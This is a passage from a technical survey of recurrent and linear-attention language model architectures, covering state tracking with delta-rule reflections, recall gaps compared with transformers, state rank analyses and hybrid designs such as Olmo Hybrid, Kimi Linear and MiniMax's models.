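Merrill and colleagues trained models on three tasks with 60 possible states each, and looked for the fewest layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy. In one task, the states were the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. One layer of a classical recurrent network was enough for long sequences of this task, while S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. These three also needed more layers for longer sequences on a second task in which order matters, although that task is in TC0. Either these architectures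 cannot express everything in TC0, or training fails to find the solution. S4 and Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformer, and never more.

### How the delta rule can swap two items

The delta rule, which earlier served to correct stored values, has a transition that is not diagonal. The matrix $I - \beta k k^T$, with a key of length 1, leaves every direction at right angles to $k$ unchanged and multiplies the direction of $k$ by $1 - \beta$. Strengths from 0 to 1 therefore keep, shrink or erase what lies along $k$. At $\beta = 2$ the eigenvalue is −1 and the transition is a reflection. For memory correction this would be pointless, since it turns the error in a recalled value into its opposite. For tracking it is exactly what is missing. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the matrix $2kk^T$ has the rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Subtracting it from $I$ leaves a transition with the rows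 $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, which swaps the two rows of the state. A state with the single column $(1, 2, 3)$ can represent three cups. A reflection with the key $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ gives $(2,1,3)$, and one with $(0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$ then gives $(2,3,1)$. In the opposite order the result is $(3,1,2)$.

Grazzi and colleagues therefore doubled DeltaNet's write strength and replaced each decay $s$ in Mamba with $2s - 1$. All eigenvalues then lie between −1 and 1, so the transitions still cannot make the state grow without bound. They trained the models on strings of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The table shows the best score from three runs, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sLSTM is a nonlinear recurrent network.

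| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| sLSTM | | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

The arithmetic is modular, so it needs only a fixed number of states when there are no brackets. Brackets require a memory for nested expressions, which the theory does not cover, and every model did poorly on arithmetic with brackets.

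Grazzi and colleagues tested DeltaNet on tracking permutations of five objects, and counted a sequence as correct only if every intermediate order was right. When each token either swapped two objects or changed nothing, a one-layer DeltaNet with reflections learned the task from sequences of 32 tokens and continued to work on longer ones. With strengths limited to at most 1, even a five-layer DeltaNet worked only slightly beyond the training length. Any permutation can be written as a series of swaps, so one reflection per token is enough to take DeltaNet beyond TC0, if TC0 and NC1 differ.

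When one token could stand for any of the 120 permutations, all the models failed before 30 tokens. When each permutation was spread over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet with reflections succeeded on sequences of up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. Mamba did poorly in every version, with or without negative decays.

### Several reflections per token

A permutation that moves $m$ objects is a product of at most $m - 1$ swaps, so an arbitrary permutation of five objects may need four reflections. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, let the layer take $n_h$ delta-rule steps for each token, with a separate key, value and strength for each step. The transition becomes

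$$A_t = \left(I - \beta_{t,n_h} k_{t,n_h} k_{t,n_h}^T\right) \cdots \left(I - \beta_{t,1} k_{t,1} k_{t,1}^T\right)$$

The keys must differ, because repeated steps along one key are equivalent to a single step. Two reflections with different keys make a rotation by twice the angle between the keys. Keys 60 degrees apart therefore give a 120-degree rotation, which can be used to count modulo 3 because three such rotations return the state to its starting point.

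Grazzi and colleagues proved that, with enough factors and layers, such models can follow any finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed number of states according to its input. An automaton with $Q$ states may need up to $2^Q$ layers, although they conjecture that far fewer are enough. The strengths must be able to exceed 1. Otherwise each transition either changes nothing or shrinks some part of the model's state, so it can never be a pure rotation or swap.

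Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of up to 512. Tracking permutations of three objects required two reflections per token, and five objects required four, as the theory predicts. Four objects needed only two instead of the predicted three, and so did the 60 even permutations of five objects. Both sets of permutations correspond to rotations of a solid body in three dimensions, and any such rotation is a product of two reflections. The trained model for four objects used this shortcut: in one of its heads, both strengths were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, and three dimensions accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in the keys. Models with strengths limited to 1 did not learn even the training length, whatever the number of steps.

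Adding layers was a poor substitute for adding reflections. With one reflection per token, models needed three layers to handle three objects, and five layers were not enough for four. Siems and colleagues proved that two layers can be enough for three objects, so a proof that some weights solve a task does not mean that training will find them.

### What each remedy costs

All the linear remedies remain compatible with a parallel scan, but they differ in how much work each token takes.

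| Change to the recurrence | What one layer can then follow | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decays from −1 to 1 | Parity | No extra arithmetic, but fast code that adds logarithms of decays no longer works directly |
| Rotation by a token-dependent angle | Counting modulo any number | Running sums of angles and rotated keys and queries |
| One reflection per token | Swaps of two objects | None beyond the ordinary delta rule |
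| $n_h$ reflections per token | Permutations that move up to $n_h + 1$ objects | About $n_h$ times the time of DeltaNet's recurrence, and more parameters |
| Any matrix per token | Any finite automaton | Products of full matrices |
| A nonlinear update | Any finite automaton | No ordinary parallel scan |

The logarithm problem affects Mamba-2 and gated linear attention because their implementations use this trick for numerical accuracy. DeltaProduct reuses DeltaNet's code by treating each token as $n_h$ tokens and keeping only the last output of each group. Multiplying two full $128 \times 128$ matrices takes about 2.1 million multiplications, compared with 128 for two diagonal ones. Merrill and colleagues found that a version of S4 with a full matrix for each token learned the permutation tasks in one layer, but they left open whether such a model is practical for language.

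In *Yggdrasil*, each layer uses a tree and the output of the layer below to select one transition from a stored collection, instead of computing a new matrix for every token. A stack of such layers can follow any finite automaton.

### Effects on language modelling

State tracking has so far helped much less in language modeling than in these artificial tasks. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet and Mamba on 100 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity on held-out text was slightly worse with negative eigenvalues. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on standard language benchmarks.

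| Model | Eigenvalues 0 to 1 | Eigenvalues −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 340 million parameters | 46.1 | 45.8 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 53.1 | 52.4 |
| Mamba, 370 million parameters | 47.3 | 48.2 |

DeltaNet's perplexity fell at both sizes on code and mathematics, where one would expect state tracking to matter. It rose slightly on trivia questions, which depend on memorised facts. Mamba's perplexity rose on all of these texts, despite its better benchmark average. Grazzi and colleagues suspect a trade-off between state tracking and associative recall, but their retrieval results are mixed. The smaller DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues improved on two extraction tasks and fell from 11.8 to 6.6 percent on a third.

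DeltaProduct also had lower perplexity than DeltaNet, though only modestly when both had the same number of parameters. The gain was clearer on long texts, where models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens with three steps per token lost little accuracy at 16,384. Siems and colleagues attribute this to faster forgetting, because three steps per token can clear a state of 128 rows in about 43 tokens instead of 128. If they are right, the gain on long texts comes from better memory management and is little evidence that tracking permutations helps.

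Results from 2026 do not separate the two effects either. Lahoti and colleagues added rotations to Mamba-3 to increase its expressivity and ability to track states, but its small lead over Mamba-2 in perplexity could also come from its new write rule and learned constants. Luo and colleagues found a gain with complex poles, but its cause is also unclear, because oscillating signals can help prediction even in text that requires no exact tracking.

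## What trained language models recall, and what attention layers add

Recurrent language models are still clearly worse than transformers at recall, and a lack of capacity does not seem to fully explain the gap. A single linear-attention layer with 131,072 state entries can learn to recall more than 3,000 random pairs, yet models with 20 such layers often fail to find one fact in a document of about 2,000 tokens.

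### Recall as the explanation in 2023 and 2024

In *Zoology*, the 2023 paper that introduced MQAR, Arora and colleagues examined where models without attention predict text worse than transformers. They singled out tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text. For example, if an article has mentioned "Port Elvar", a model can predict "Elvar" after the next "Port" only by recalling the earlier mention. Arora and colleagues attributed most of the gap to these tokens, which made up 6.4 percent of their text.

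A 2024 follow-up introduced Based, a model that combines linear attention with softmax attention over a short window, and found that a larger state improves recall but slows generation. *Just read twice*, also from 2024, showed that the order of the input matters too. A recurrent model can store just the relevant parts of a document if it reads the question first. Otherwise, it has to store the document with no indication of what will be relevant. Repeating the whole prompt also helps, because the second reading of the document comes after the question.

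### Repeated words and exact cues

Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the *Zoology* analysis in 2026 with newer layers. They trained language models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, in contexts of 4,096 tokens. One model used softmax attention. The others used DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) or gated linear attention with a decay per row, all inside the same surrounding block. Only 1.7 percent of tokens in this text completed a repeated rare pair, partly because the dataset and tokenizer differed from those in *Zoology*.

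The table gives each model's loss on held-out text, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right token. A loss that is 0.69 higher means the model gave the right token half the probability. The last two columns show how far each model's loss is above or below that of softmax attention.

| Token to predict | Softmax | DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
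| End of a repeated rare pair | 0.89 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| – first seen 1 to 511 tokens back | | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| – first seen 512 or more tokens back | | +0.46 | +0.33 |
| All other tokens | 2.39 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

The gap on repeated pairs grows sharply with distance, but these tokens no longer explain most of the difference in average loss. Weighted by token count, repeated rare pairs account for only about 7 percent of DeltaNet's total disadvantage, though this figure misses any recall that does not involve a rare pair. KDA has a lower average loss than softmax attention despite doing worse on these pairs. A recurrent model can now match a transformer's average loss and still be much worse at recall.

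DeltaNet and KDA trail softmax attention much further when a rare token repeats after the same preceding token, so distance alone does not cause the gap. When a rare token occurred for the second time at least 512 tokens after the first, DeltaNet's loss was 0.15 above that of softmax attention if a different token preceded it this time, and 0.66 above if the same token did. For KDA, the figures were 0.02 and 0.52. All models had lower loss when the preceding token was the same, but the loss fell far more for softmax attention, which can match the preceding token and copy what followed it.

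Question answering shows the same pattern. In one test the prompt ended with "The player who kicked the longest field goal is Shaun", and the model had to continue with the surname. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced such prompts with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, here "when the kicker Shaun". With the original prompts, KDA averaged 30.2 percent on four question-answering tests and softmax attention averaged 29.3 percent. With the four words, KDA rose to 52.6 percent and softmax attention to 68.7 percent. Without the document, the four words gave at most 7.2 percent, so the models were using the document.

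A further control replaced the answer throughout the document with a random one. On the trivia question set TriviaQA, softmax attention reproduced the replacement in 16.4 percent of cases with the original prompt, and KDA in 14.4 percent. The four-word cue raised these figures to 73.8 and 60.3 percent. Two models that look equally good at answering questions can thus differ considerably in how well they retrieve text. On extracting facts from documents, where the standard prompts already resemble the source's wording, softmax attention scored 52.1 percent and KDA 21.0 percent even without the cue.

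### Copying before and after fine-tuning

Copying a passage is the extreme case of an exact cue, because every token of the copy has a matching context in the original. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the DeltaNet and softmax models the same passage twice in a row and counted how many tokens of the repetition each model predicted correctly. Each model received the correct preceding tokens at every position, so it could guess some tokens of the repetition from the wording alone.

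For a passage of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention reached 95.4 percent and DeltaNet 56 percent. For 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50 percent, the same as it achieved without having seen the passage. Softmax attention fell to 33 percent because the passage and its copy together were twice as long as any text in its training.

They then fine-tuned both models on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. DeltaNet now copied 4,096 tokens with 99.8 percent accuracy, and the softmax attention model copied them perfectly. DeltaNet was more accurate on longer passages, with 62 percent at 16,384 tokens, while the softmax model reached only 3 percent at 8,192. After more training on long passages, DeltaNet copied 16,384 tokens with 98 percent accuracy and 32,768 tokens with 77 percent.

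The state was the same size throughout, so the capacity was already there after ordinary training, but the model had not learned to use it. Single layers were measured to hold about one pair for every 36 state entries. At that ratio, 20 layers of this size could together hold about 73,000 random pairs, far more than a context of 4,096 tokens can contain.

However, this fine-tuning is useless for building a language model. DeltaNet's accuracy on new passages fell from 49.4 to 22.4 percent.

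### Two changes to training

Recall seldom helps a model predict ordinary text, so Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for ways to make it useful more often without giving up language modelling. In one method, sentence repetition, they copied runs of whole sentences, averaging 64 tokens, to a later point in the same text. With 10 percent repetition, the share of tokens that complete a repeated rare pair rose from 1.7 to 2.86 percent.

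The other change gives more weight in the loss to tokens that a model predicts better with a long context. For every token, training compares the probability $p_{\text{long}}$ that the model assigns with the full text and the probability $p_{\text{short}}$ that it assigns when it sees only a window of at most 512 tokens. The weight of the token is

$$w = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{long}}}{p_{\text{short}}},\; 5\right)$$

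if the ratio exceeds $e \approx 2.72$ and the short window contains at least 128 earlier tokens. Otherwise the weight is 1. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 with the longer context counts three times, one that rises to 0.2 counts once, and one that rises to 0.6 reaches the cap of 5. This costs one additional forward pass. A weakness of the rule is that it only strengthens what the model can already do to some extent. If the model cannot yet use a distant cue, the two probabilities are equal and the token gets no extra weight.

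They applied the changes during the last 20 percent of training, with the same architecture and the same number of tokens. In the table, the extraction column averages two tests with documents and web pages, and the questions column averages the four question-answering tests. The exact-cue column averages all six tests with four-word prompts. The perplexity column averages two language-modelling tests.

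| Model and training | Extraction (%) | Questions (%) | Exact cue (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard | 21.0 | 30.2 | 43.6 | 27.8 |
| KDA, repetition | 31.1 | 30.7 | 58.7 | 28.2 |
| KDA, reweighted loss | 29.5 | 35.2 | 51.7 | 29.2 |
| KDA, both | 39.1 | 35.1 | 66.1 | 29.7 |
| KDA, both from the start | 48.9 | 36.2 | | 29.6 |
| Softmax, standard | 52.1 | 29.3 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Softmax, both | 65.4 | 36.1 | 81.5 | 32.8 |

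Repetition mostly helps extraction, and reweighting also helps question answering. Across the four recurrent models, combining them raised extraction by 18.5 points, question answering by 5.2 points, and perplexity by 2.0. It also lowered the loss on distant repeated pairs to that of the softmax model with standard training. Using both changes from the start helped KDA further without a larger increase in perplexity, although the repeated sentences displaced more new text.

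When the repetition rate rose from 10 to 58 percent, KDA's extraction score fell to 29.7 percent and its perplexity rose to 30.8. Counting every repeated rare pair five times in the loss raised the extraction score by only 2.6 points.

The gains are less reliable when a model has to write out a whole answer. In needle tests, when given the correct preceding tokens, KDA with both changes from the start predicted 98.1 percent of answer tokens correctly, up from 91.9. But it generated the complete answer only 54.4 percent of the time, up from 37.2. A random identifier has many tokens, and a single wrong token makes the answer wrong. On some needle tests and lengths, each change made some models' scores collapse.

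### What state size still explains

These experiments show that state size alone does not explain the recall gap, because KDA's extraction score more than doubled while its state stayed the same size. Lindqvist and Orvieto point to two other causes that earlier researchers had proposed: linear attention spreads its weight too smoothly to single out one token, and decay favours recent text. Both make recall harder to learn, even if the state is large enough to hold the information.

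However, the recurrent models caught up with a softmax model that had standard training. Softmax attention benefits from the same two changes, and when both models receive them, its lead in extraction shrinks only from 31 to 26 points. With exact cues, the lead shrinks from 25 to 15 points. A transformer therefore still learns more recall from the same text.

The limits from counting still apply. All the benchmark documents in this study fit into a few thousand tokens. By the same rough ratio that gives 73,000 pairs for the whole model, a text with 200,000 unrelated facts would overload the state no matter how well the model was trained. A larger state can help even when it is not full, because it reduces interference in each read, which makes a usable memory easier to learn. This may be why Based improved with state size in experiments far from any hard limit.

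### What the states of trained models look like

The singular values of a trained model's state also indicate how much of the state the model uses. Any matrix can be written as a weighted sum of outer products of unit vectors, with the left vectors at right angles to one another and the right vectors too. The weights are the singular values. If a few are large and the rest are negligible, the state effectively stores only a few directions, however many entries it has.

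Two studies from February 2026 measured this, but they define "effective rank" differently. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the singular values larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) divides the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest. For a state with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first definition gives 4, which is full rank, and the second gives 1.03, close to the minimum of 1.

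Sun and colleagues examined Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model from Alibaba in which most layers are Gated DeltaNet. Each token raises the rank of a head's state by at most 1, and the rank cannot exceed 128, the number of rows in the state. In about half of the heads the rank climbed towards 128, while in the other half it stayed close to zero. Each head stayed in the same group throughout each text and across prose, code and mathematics, so the split appears to be fixed in the learned weights. The exception was endlessly repeated input, which kept the rank low because it adds few new directions.

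They then removed one group or the other and measured accuracy in percent.

| Model | Heads removed | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | Needle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | none | 75.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Instruct | high rank | 68.8 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Instruct | low rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 46.9 |
| Thinking | none | 78.1 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Thinking | high rank | 65.6 | 90.6 | 62.5 |
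| Thinking | low rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 43.8 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant. They suggest that these heads store everything and fill up with noise, while low-rank heads store selectively. They use this to cut the memory for the states by 38.9 percent. The low-rank heads clearly matter more, but "redundant" does not fit the Thinking model, which lost 28 points on the needle test without its high-rank heads. Every score is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions, so the Instruct model's loss of 3.1 points would be a single question.

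Nazari and Rusch kept all the heads and made each state smaller by deleting whole entries from the keys and queries. Without the short convolution before the recurrence, one could first rotate the keys and queries together so that the least used directions line up with certain rows of the state, then delete those rows. The rotation would not affect linear attention, because the dot products stay the same. But the convolution has a separate filter for each entry of a key, and a rotation would mix the entries. One way to choose which entries to keep uses gradients of the loss. Another looks for a set of entries that are as independent of one another as possible.

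In a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters, deleting half of each state in this second way, followed by brief fine-tuning, changed perplexity on WikiText from 16.8 to 16.3 and average accuracy on standard tests from 59.4 to 58.0 percent. Even deleting random entries gave a perplexity of 16.9 and an accuracy of 57.8 percent. Generation became up to about 50 percent faster. On these measures, half of the state seems to be spare.

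Recall fell much more, with accuracy on needle tests of 4,096 tokens dropping from 81.3 to 61.9 percent. Perplexity does not show this drop because so few tokens depend on distant recall. Deleting entries from finished keys makes the keys overlap more than the model learned to handle, so the result does not contradict the finding that models underuse their capacity. A model trained with half the state from the start might do better.

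A lopsided state also makes reads sensitive to errors in the query. A small error can greatly change the output if it points along a strong direction of the state while the query points along a weak one. Nazari and Rusch prove that the worst-case magnification of the relative error is at least $\sqrt{d/r}$, where $r$ is the effective rank by their definition and $d$ is its largest possible value. With $d = 128$ and $r = 2$, this lower bound is 8.

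They also halved the recurrent states in Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model. Its accuracy on the same needle tests stayed at 100 percent, presumably because its attention layers do the retrieving. Removing the low-rank heads of Qwen3-Next, a cruder change made without fine-tuning, damaged its performance in mathematics as badly as in retrieval. Qwen3-Next may need its recurrent layers but store the needle elsewhere.

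### Hybrid models

A hybrid model has mostly recurrent layers and a few softmax attention layers, each with a full cache. The caches still grow with the text, but if only one layer in four has one, they take a quarter of the memory they would if every layer did.

Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, uses this ratio. Three KDA layers alternate with one layer of softmax attention, which compresses its keys and values as DeepSeek-V2 does. The attention layers have no position encoding and rely on the recurrent layers for information about order. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion active per token. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear outperformed a version trained the same way with attention in every layer, needed up to 75 percent less cache, and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

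Of the 2026 studies, *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the closest large-scale comparison. The team took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its layers with Gated DeltaNet. Unlike Kimi Linear and the Qwen hybrids, their version allows write strengths up to 2, so its transitions can swap items as well as erase them. Each replaced layer had used attention over a sliding window of 4,096 tokens and needed a 16 MiB cache, whereas a Gated DeltaNet state takes about 1 MiB.

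When trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer. After the first phase of training, it was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but 2.5 points worse at code. After a second phase with selected data, it led in every group of tests used to guide Olmo 3's development. On four tests held back from that development, it was clearly ahead on one, slightly ahead on another and slightly behind on two.

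The long-text scores are percentages and need some care to interpret. RULER tests retrieval and tracking at different text lengths. YaRN stretches the position encoding to longer texts, and DroPE removes it after most of the training.

| Model | Extension method | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
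| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's lead of 14.1 points over the transformer Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens. When both models use the same extension method, the lead is 6 points. The rest comes from removing the position encoding, which they did not try on Olmo 3. They suspect that removing it suits hybrids especially well because the recurrent layers already encode order. Olmo 3 was ahead at 4,000 tokens, where its sliding windows covered nearly the whole text.

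They argue that hybrids do more than combine the strengths of their two kinds of layer. In their main example, a program defines a list of $n$ bits and five variables that hold positions in the list. Many lines then swap the contents of variables, and the model must give the bit at the position that variable `a` holds at the end. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow arbitrarily many swaps, assuming the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ. A recurrent model cannot hold a list that outgrows its state. A hybrid can track the swaps in its recurrent layers and then look up one bit with attention. It can also fetch all five bits first and then track how they move. In small experiments with growing lists and numbers of swaps, the hybrid stayed accurate while the transformer and the recurrent model lost accuracy.

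The same two steps can solve every problem in NC1, such as evaluating a logical formula of any depth, if enough blank tokens are appended to the input as room for computation. It is less certain that this explains the better results on ordinary text, because MMLU questions do not require tracking thousands of swaps.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax is the best-known developer to have tried a hybrid and then dropped it. The journalist 李 (2026) traces its decisions in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, written for the technology site Leiphone.

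MiniMax first hoped to use linear attention alone. A 15-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as a transformer, but larger ones had trouble finding precise details in long texts. After about 3,700 experiments, the company settled on one softmax layer after every seven linear ones. It used this design in MiniMax-01, a 456-billion-parameter model released in January 2025.

At larger scale, the hybrid showed a second weakness, which the benchmarks used in its development had not revealed. It was worse than full attention at reasoning that links several facts from different places in the text. The team designed new tests, changed the training and closed the gap in small experiments. But it could not rule out further weaknesses in a larger model, so it used full attention throughout for M2, later in 2025. 李 describes the extra cost as insurance against unknown losses of ability.

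This is more a reason to distrust small-scale tests of hybrids than evidence that hybrids fail. MiniMax-01 also had half the proportion of softmax layers that Kimi Linear has, and its linear layers did not use the delta rule, so its results may not apply to the newer designs.

MiniMax changed its attention mechanism again when its models began to work as agents. An agent's context fills up with search results, code and error messages over dozens of rounds, and full attention requires more computation with each round. M3, from June 2026, uses sparse attention, which keeps the history but selects only a small part of it to attend to at each step. According to MiniMax, M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token at a context of a million tokens.

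Other developers have replaced the remaining full attention in hybrids with sparse attention. 李 gives two examples from 2026. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three Gated DeltaNet layers alternate with one sparse attention layer. In GLM-5.3-Flash, 34 of the 45 layers use KDA, the recurrent layer that another company developed for Kimi Linear, and the other 11 use a form of sparse attention that originated at DeepSeek.

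### Log-linear attention

A memory can also grow more slowly than a cache. Guo and colleagues' log-linear attention keeps one state for each of several blocks of tokens, and blocks merge the way a binary counter carries, as in prefix-scannable models. After 13 tokens, it has states for blocks of 8, 4 and 1 tokens. In plain linear attention, merging two blocks means adding their matrices.

To read, the layer applies the query to every state and adds up the results with weights $\lambda$ that it computes for the current token:

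$$o_t = \sum_{\ell} \lambda_t^{(\ell)} \left(S_t^{(\ell)}\right)^T q_t$$

If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary linear attention, because the states add up to its single state. Separate weights let the layer read a recent block without interference from the rest of the text.

They help less with old content. The largest block always contains at least half of the text, so after a million tokens, more than 500,000 of them share one matrix. If the noise in a read grows with the square root of the number of stored pairs, using separate blocks instead of a single state reduces the noise when reading from that block by a factor of at most 1.4. The design relies on recent text needing more detail than distant text, which is often true of language but not of a needle-in-a-haystack test.

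This only works if the weights suit the token. The original design computes them with a linear function of the token, and they vary little. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (Amin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small nonlinear network instead. In very small models on MQAR with 32 pairs, the original version averaged 2.9 percent accuracy over one set of training runs and 60.9 percent over another, while the new version averaged 57.9 and 99.6 percent. Each version's best run recalled more than 99 percent, so the new weights seem to make training more reliable rather than enlarge the memory. On Wikipedia text, the one comparison with repeated runs showed a negligible difference, with perplexities of 256.8 and 257.0.

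### Switching between attention and recurrence within a text

In ordinary hybrids, the layers that use attention are fixed. *Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026) introduces Oryx, a design that can switch the whole model between attention and recurrence at any token. Every layer computes one key and one value per token and uses them to update both a cache and a recurrent state. The active mode produces the output. The two modes have separate queries but share more than 90 percent of the parameters.

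During training, Li and colleagues divided each text into chunks of 128 tokens and randomly assigned each chunk to recurrence or attention, with about three recurrent chunks for every attention chunk. Mixing modes within a text was necessary because some models trained with a single mode per text predicted badly after a switch from recurrence to attention.

Because Oryx's two modes share their keys and values, the model can read a text in one mode and answer a question about it in the other, which is impossible with separate models. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for two models with 1.4 billion parameters, one with Mamba-2 as its recurrent mode and one with Gated DeltaNet. Retrieval covers six tasks on real documents, in which the second mode handled only the last 2.5 percent of the tokens and the answer.

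| Mode for the document | Mode for question and answer | Mamba-2: retrieval | Mamba-2: needle | Gated DeltaNet: retrieval | Gated DeltaNet: needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention | 44.0 | 93.6 | 41.1 | 99.1 |
| Recurrent | Attention | 43.9 | 85.1 | 41.4 | 97.5 |
| Attention | Recurrent | 30.5 | 36.7 | 32.3 | 87.1 |
| Recurrent | Recurrent | 31.0 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 80.8 |

On real documents, performance depends almost entirely on whether the model uses attention or recurrence for the question. A model that read the document with recurrence and switched to attention for the question did as well as a separately trained transformer, which scored 42.6 percent. When it read with attention and switched to recurrence, it did no better than with recurrence alone. The vectors that a recurrent model computes while reading evidently contain what it needs for the answer. Information is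 lost when the layer adds those vectors into one matrix and reads them back out.

Oryx saves computation but no memory, since it must keep the full cache as well as the state in case attention is needed later. Li and colleagues also choose the switching points by hand and leave learning them to future work.

*Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) describes a model in which each head learns to choose between softmax and linear attention for each token. The share of softmax attention depended on the kind of text. For example, one head used it often for novels and stories but much less for program code. Several heads ended up using only linear attention. No head used softmax attention for every token, although one came close.
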